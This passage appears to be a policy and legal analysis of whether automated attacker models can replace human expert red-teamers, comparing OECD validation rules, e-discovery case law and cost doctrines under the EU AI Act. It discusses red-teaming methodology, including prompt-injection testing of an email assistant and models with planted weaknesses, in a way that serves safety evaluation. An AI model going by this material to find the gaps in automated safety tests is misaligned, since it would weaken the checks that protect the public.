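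Kovatch (2024) reports in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34* that the OECD's national coordinators adopted a proposal to update Guidance Document 34. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, the revision will include clearer criteria for deciding when a method is ready for validation.

### What both fields require

Judges and chemical regulators both compare the substitute with the existing method's actual performance rather than with perfection. This is fair to the new method, but it requires measuring the old one, which experts in both fields had trusted for decades without measuring. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 study in which trained searchers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found 20%. Many animal tests also entered regulatory use without formal validation, and the OECD accepts them because of their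 history of use.

Both also approve a method for a stated use. Peck stressed that his ruling did not endorse any product or mean that the same protocol would suit every case. An OECD test is valid only within its defined range.

Lawyers and toxicologists both check for misses. Lawyers read a random sample of what the software discarded, which shows how the method performed on the real material. Toxicologists run the test on coded samples of harmful chemicals and count how many it catches. Coded samples work better for rare harms, because the tester can include as many harmful examples as necessary.

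Disclosure is the fourth shared condition. MSL agreed to show its opponents the documents it had used to train the software, including those it had marked irrelevant. The OECD asks for a public protocol and independent review.

Peck and the OECD differ mainly in when they expect evidence that a method works. Peck approved the software before anyone knew how well it would work on MSL's emails, because he could supervise the process and order more training. The OECD wants the evidence first, because a test guideline may govern thousands of later decisions that nobody will check individually. A company that tests a model just before release is in a situation closer to the OECD's, unless it delays the release until the checks are complete.

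### How far the conditions apply to AI models

The requirement of a stated use applies to AI testing almost unchanged. If a developer showed that its tools can replace people in testing prompt injection against an email assistant, that would not entitle it to replace its virologists. The disclosure requirement also applies, but AI developers have no equivalent of the opposing party in a lawsuit, who has good reason to look for missed documents. A regulator or an independent evaluator would have to review the disclosures instead, in confidence if the attacker model is too dangerous to publish.

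The check for misses applies only in part to testing an AI model. MSL's emails were a fixed set that stayed the same while the software sorted them, so a random sample of the discards was drawn from everything the software could have missed. An AI model accepts an endless variety of inputs, and its adversaries will look for ones that nobody has tested. A random sample of passed answers can reveal the grader's misses, but not attacks that the attacker model never tried.

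The attacker therefore needs a check more like the OECD's coded chemicals, such as a trial on models with planted weaknesses. The OECD recommends reassessing a test when the procedure changes or new findings cast doubt on it. Evaluators would have to repeat the attacker's trial more often than toxicologists repeat theirs, because developers train each new model against the attacks they already know.

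The comparison with existing performance has to be stricter for AI safety tests than for document review, because a missed document rarely causes a catastrophe. A court can order another search, as one English court did at an extra cost of about £2 million, but nobody can take back a working recipe for a toxin. Average recall is too crude a measure for such cases. In the request about accounting deals, the human reviewers found 79.9% of the relevant documents and the software found 67.3%. If those estimates are right, the reviewers found, and the software missed, at least 12.6% of all the relevant documents.

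A judge can tolerate missing emails if they repeat what others show. In a safety test, the missing share might include the one failure that matters. To be equivalent, the substitute therefore has to find at least what the experts would find, not just match their score, and the most dangerous failures have to be counted separately. Peck's concern about a single hot document and the OECD's demand for comparable or better protection both lend some support to this standard.

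Reference answers are the hardest part to transfer from these precedents to AI testing. A senior lawyer can read an email and decide whether it is relevant. Toxicologists can test with known poisons, but good human data are scarce, so they often have to use animal results as the reference. Experts can also label an AI model's answers, but not failures that nobody has found.

Under an OECD rule, developers whose method addresses an effect that lacks adequate reference data should use all the evidence available, accept that a rigorous assessment may be impossible, and preferably have the method's status reviewed periodically. This rule could justify adding an AI attacker to a testing programme before anyone can fully validate it.

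Replacing an established method requires more evidence. The OECD calls for an adequate set of reference results from the original test, so that reviewers can compare the new test with it. An AI developer would likewise need a record of what its human experts tested, how long they spent and which failures they found. A company that never employed expert red-teamers, or kept no record of their work, has nothing to compare its automated attacker with.

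## Whether lower cost can justify replacing human experts

Suppose the company with the weekend test concedes that human experts might find failures its attacker model missed, but argues that they would cost too much. The weekend test cost €5,000 and a human campaign would cost €300,000, so the company sees no reason to pay 60 times as much for what may be a small gain. Several bodies of law allow this kind of argument, but they count cost in different ways.

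### Five ways the law counts cost

In EU machinery law, "state of the art" includes the idea of reasonable cost. According to the European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, what is reasonable depends on the total cost of the category of machine and on how serious the harm would be. Cost carries more weight when the worst outcome is a minor injury that heals fully. When a machine could kill someone, the cost "barrier" is extremely high, so a manufacturer can rarely use price to justify leaving out an adequate existing solution.

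Data protection law treats cost and the state of the art as separate factors. *Article 32 Security of processing* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm when choosing these measures. No factor has a fixed weight. A small club can therefore decline an expensive security system for its membership list, but the measures it chooses must still suit the risk.

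Industrial pollution law considers cost mainly at the level of a whole industry. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive (*Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2010), regulators base emission limits on the "best available techniques". A technique is available if the sector can use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering its costs and advantages. A single plant can get a weaker limit only if its location, local environment or technical characteristics make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit, so a shortage of money alone does not qualify. The regulator must also record its reasons, ensure that the plant causes no significant pollution, and review the exception at least every four years.

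English safety law favours precaution more strongly. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered when a mine owner could leave an underground road unsecured because securing it was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The owner escapes liability only if the two are in "gross disproportion", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. CASCAIDr's case note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) stresses that the owner has to prove this.

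Britain's workplace safety regulator has applied the same test well beyond mining. It has historically held that employers should take a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, according to *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* in SHP, a magazine for safety professionals. The article notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case and predates Britain's main workplace safety statute.

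The American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) sets a lower bar. A barge had broken loose and sunk in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or

B < P × L.

The table applies the five standards to a measure that costs €300,000 and can be expected to prevent €200,000 of harm.

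| Standard | Must the company pay for the measure? |
|---|---|
| Reasonable cost (machinery guide) | Probably, if people could die, but probably not for minor injuries |
| One factor among several (GDPR) | Depends on the other factors |
| Best available techniques (Industrial Emissions Directive) | Yes, if the measure is viable for the sector and the site has no special obstacle |
| Gross disproportion (*Edwards*) | Probably, since the cost is only 1.5 times the benefit |
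| Burden against expected loss (*Carroll Towing*) | No |

Under all five, the company has to consider what the experts would add. The weekend test's low price does not make the human campaign less affordable, so it matters only if the test has already found most of what the experts would find, in which case their work would prevent less harm.

### How far cost counts under the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention cost. The GDPR mentions it in the same sentence as the state of the art, so EU legislators evidently can include cost explicitly when they want to. The company could reply that "state of the art" already includes cost, as it does for machinery. But the Commission bases that reading on a recital of the Machinery Directive, so it does not automatically apply to other laws.

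The company has a stronger argument in the Act's proportionality requirement. Under *Article 56* of the AI Act, on codes of practice, measures for assessing and managing systemic risks must be proportionate to the severity and probability of those risks. This helps a company whose model poses little danger, but it doesn't let a company with a dangerous model do less because its budget is tight. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly describes the Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution with a proportionality that spares low-risk uses undue burdens. Models with systemic risk are at the other end of that range.

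Recital (c) of the Code applies the same principle to signatories. The degree of scrutiny, particularly the level of detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the systemic risk. Signatories also do not need to repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. If a company's experts spent a month on the spring model and the autumn update changes only its writing style, the company could reasonably rely on much of that work.

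Recital (f), on more efficient methods, is the company's best argument for replacing experts. But efficiency counts only once the company has shown that the cheaper method protects people at least as well, so a large saving can't justify even a small loss of safety. Other EU rules work the same way. Under the pollution directive, a new technique counts as "emerging" if it could offer better protection, or at least the same protection at a greater saving. The Commission's machinery guide lets manufacturers depart from a harmonised standard if their alternative is at least as safe.

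The rules are more lenient for smaller firms. Recital 109 of the AI Act calls for compliance proportionate to the type of provider, with simplified routes for small and medium-sized enterprises that "should not represent an excessive cost". Recital (h) of the Code also provides for simplified compliance, such as an exemption from some reporting commitments. Article 56 of the Act requires reporting commitments to reflect a participant's size and capacity.

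A start-up could argue from Recital 109 that a €300,000 campaign is an excessive cost. The argument has some force because the recital is not limited to paperwork. But a toxin recipe is equally dangerous whether 50 people or 5,000 made the model that produced it, and the more specific provisions mostly ease reporting. The start-up would also have to explain how it could afford to train a model above the Act's computing threshold but not to test it. If training cost €30 million, the campaign would add 1%. Providers could reduce the cost by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, as recital (e) of the Code encourages.

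### Whether the Code requires human testers

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the relevant risk. Samwald and colleagues list indicative qualifications, such as a relevant doctorate, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. These qualifications apply to people, so a company would be unlikely to meet the requirement by showing that its attacker model has extensive knowledge of biology.

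However, the appendix does not require the team to write attacks or grade answers by hand. The Code lists red-teaming as an example of an evaluation method without specifying who or what should carry it out. Its glossary also mentions labelling bias, "particularly" in evaluations that involve human annotators, which suggests that other evaluations may not use them.

The appendix is better read as requiring qualified people to design the test and examine enough of the results to vouch for it, while machines may do most of the attacking and grading. On the narrowest reading, a virologist could approve the test plan and leave the rest to software, but that would defeat the appendix's purpose, which is for the mix of skills to produce a "holistic and multi-disciplinary understanding" of the risk. A virologist who sees only a success rate of 0.02% can't tell whether the attacker asked sensible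 questions. Providers must also pay for enough engineering support to inspect the results and fix bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators to test the model. The glossary defines "independent external" as a natural or legal person who does not depend on the provider and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. An AI system is neither, so it can't be the evaluator, although the evaluator may use one. An outside firm that only reran the provider's own attacker and grader would formally be independent, but it would repeat those tools' mistakes.

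The appendix makes exceptions for similarly safe or safer models and for providers that searched early but could not appoint qualified evaluators. Providers using the second exception must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. High cost is not grounds for an exception, though smaller firms can ask the AI Office for support or resources.

These appendices do not bind a company that has not signed the Code, but officials would probably ask what it uses instead of the outside evaluators.

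### What human testing costs

Few published figures exist on the cost of expert red-teaming. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, say without giving amounts that external red-teaming takes a lot of time and money, and warn that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to do it at scale.

Figures for prize money are easier to find. The prompt injection arena's $40,000 prize pool works out at less than $5 per successful attack. But that figure leaves out the cost of staff, computing and judging, and many of the successful attacks used the same few tricks. It also reflects what hobbyists and professionals will do for a chance of winning, so it is a poor guide to the price of a virologist's time.

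Some studies report hours instead of costs. At an assumed €150 an hour, the 144 hours experts spent testing a defence that shows text as an image would cost €21,600, or about €56 per successful strategy. The 240 hours of human attacks in the 2024 comparison on hazardous biology would cost €36,000, or about €840 per question, even without biosecurity specialists. The cost of finding a failure can therefore vary more than tenfold between subjects.

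At €150 an hour, the €300,000 campaign would cover 2,000 hours of expert work, enough for ten experts to work full-time for five weeks. At that rate, having experts read all 200,000 answers from the weekend test at three minutes each would take 10,000 hours and cost €1.5 million.

Automated testing also costs more than the computing bill for running the test. Training an attacker like GPT-Red takes a great deal of computing power, though the developer can spread that expense over many tests. The grader also needs a validation sample. If two experts each label 1,100 answers at three minutes per answer, the work takes 110 hours in total and costs €16,500, more than three times the price of the weekend test. A company that leaves out the validation cost is comparing the cost of an unvalidated test with that of a human campaign.

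Ahmad and colleagues warn that human testers who must think like adversaries and handle harmful material may suffer psychological harm. They also expect testers to need more knowledge as models become more capable, which will presumably make suitable experts scarcer and more expensive. These are good reasons to let machines take over the repetitive and unpleasant work.

### When a €300,000 campaign is worth its cost

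Suppose that a failure which nobody detects before release would cost society €1 billion. By the reasoning in *Carroll Towing*, the human campaign is worth its cost if

p × €1 billion > €300,000,

where p is the chance that the experts find and prevent a failure that the automated test missed. The campaign is therefore worthwhile if p is above 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000.

If the loss would be only €1 million, p has to exceed 30%, which is 1,000 times the earlier threshold even though the experts cost the same. A campaign might be that likely to find something serious in a new and barely tested product, but probably not in a mature one.

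Under the *Edwards* test, the campaign could be necessary even at a lower p. Asquith gave no figure for gross disproportion. If it begins when the cost is ten times the expected benefit, the threshold for p falls to 0.003% for the €1 billion loss and 3% for the €1 million loss.

To estimate p, it helps to break it into steps. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the automated test has missed a failure that would cause the loss. If so, the experts have a 25% chance of finding it, and the company has an 80% chance of fixing it in time. Then

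p = 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.4%.

When €1 billion is at stake, the expected benefit is €4 million, over 13 times the cost of the campaign. When €1 million is at stake, the expected benefit is €4,000, and the campaign costs 75 times as much. That cost would probably be grossly disproportionate even under *Edwards*.

These percentages are guesses, but that does not help the company much when the possible loss is large. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 10,000 past campaigns in which experts found nothing serious that the machine had missed to show from experience that p is below 0.03%. No developer has such a record. To show that p is below 30%, it would need only about ten. A company can therefore realistically use its own record to prove that experts are not worth the money when the possible harm is small, but not when it is catastrophic.

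The company could still argue for a very low p if a capability test shows that the model can't help with biological weapons even without safeguards. But it would then need to use some of its experts' time to make that test reliable.

Uncertainty counts against whoever has to prove the point, which is the mine owner under *Edwards* and the provider under the AI Act. The provider has this burden whether it relies on recital (f) of the Code or on its own alternative to the Code. Recital (g) adds the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

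Taken too far, this reasoning would justify any test, since nobody can prove that a given test has less than a 0.03% chance of preventing a disaster. The official should therefore have a concrete reason to expect that experts would find something. One such reason for human red-teaming is that, as Ahmad and colleagues report, testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that its voice mode sometimes imitated the user's own voice, and OpenAI then built safeguards and automated tests for the problem. This example is from 2024 and does not show that a current attacker model would have missed the problem, but a fixed list of goals can easily leave out problems of this kind.

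### Delay and losses to other people

The largest cost of a human campaign may be the delay. Suppose that waiting for the experts postpones the release by a month and costs the company €20 million in lost profit. The total cost is then €20.3 million, and the campaign is worthwhile at the €1 billion loss only if p exceeds about 2%. With the estimate of 0.4%, it no longer is. *Edwards* expressly counts time and trouble as well as money, so this is a better argument than the experts' fees. (At 0.4%, the cost would be about five times the benefit, which might or might not be a gross disproportion.)

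But the company can avoid much of the delay by starting the experts on an earlier version of the model and having them check the final one. It has to plan for the Code's usual 20 business days in any case. Only delay that goes beyond those 20 days, and that better planning could not prevent, should count against using human experts.

The company may also count only its own losses. If a failure would cost society €1 billion but the company expects to bear only €10 million of that, in compensation and lost business, the campaign looks worthwhile to the company only when p is above 3%, while the threshold for society is still 0.03%. Systemic risks by definition include harm to public health and safety, so the calculation should include the victims' losses. When a company submits a cost argument, the official should check whose losses it includes.

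### Full replacement and mixed testing

The company does not have to choose between the weekend test and the full campaign. It could keep the automated test and pay experts to check samples, write rubrics and probe where automation is weak. At €150 an hour, the budget might look like this:

| Expert work | Hours | Cost | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the 40 flagged answers and 2,000 random passed ones | 102 | €15,300 | The grader's mistakes |
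| Write and test rubrics | 60 | €9,000 | The grader's lack of expertise |
| Attack the model in areas where automation is weak | 170 | €25,500 | Attacks the attacker model never tried |
| Total | 332 | €49,800 | |

Samples and rubrics would not be enough on their own, because they don't reveal attacks that nobody tried. The company should therefore reserve some of the budget for direct attacks, especially in expert biology, long conversations and searches for failures nobody has specified. It could spend less on rubrics and sampling for prompt injection when the outcome can be checked.

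Suppose this €50,000 of targeted work would prevent three quarters of the failures that the full campaign would. Its p is then 0.3%, and a full campaign afterwards would add only 0.1%. The next table ignores delay.

| Loss from a failure | Benefit of targeted work (€50,000) | Added benefit of a full campaign (€300,000) | Worth paying for |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €3,000 | €1,000 | Neither |
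| €100 million | €300,000 | €100,000 | Targeted work |
| €1 billion | €3 million | €1 million | Both |

In the middle row, a full campaign without prior targeted work would also be worth its cost, since it would bring €400,000 of benefit for €300,000. It is no longer worthwhile once the company has done the targeted work.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that targeted work prevents three quarters of what the full campaign would prevent. If it prevented only a tenth, the answer in the middle row would reverse, and only the full campaign would be worth its cost. A company can estimate the real share by running both on one model and comparing the failures they find. It has to repeat the comparison from time to time because models and attackers change. Running a full campaign on every fourth model would keep the comparison up to date, at an average cost of €75,000 per model.

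Human red-teamers' findings can also improve later automated tests. When Ahmad and colleagues' red-teamers found gaps in the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an image generator, OpenAI used their prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check how the system handled them. OpenAI can rerun such tests on later models quickly and cheaply, so it recovers part of the experts' cost. Ahmad and colleagues also expect better automation to free people for the highest-value areas. OpenAI has an interest in both kinds of testing, and the paper does not measure the savings, but the arrangement makes sense because testing for a known gap costs less than discovering it.

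Fully replacing human experts is easiest to defend for repeated tests of a narrow failure that can be checked. If a company's automated attacker has matched its experts on several versions of an email assistant, and a program can verify whether a document left the mailbox, the company can reasonably stop paying people to repeat those attacks. Cost can also justify not having experts read every answer or run a new campaign after a minor update.

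For a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the company can't use cost to justify leaving out the experts. Even the €50,000 of targeted work would not be enough if the company thinks a failure could cost €1 billion, because by its own estimate the full campaign would still prevent more harm than it costs. If the company has signed the Code, it also needs outside evaluators, unless one of the two exceptions applies. If it can't afford the testing, it can postpone the release or limit access to the model until it can.
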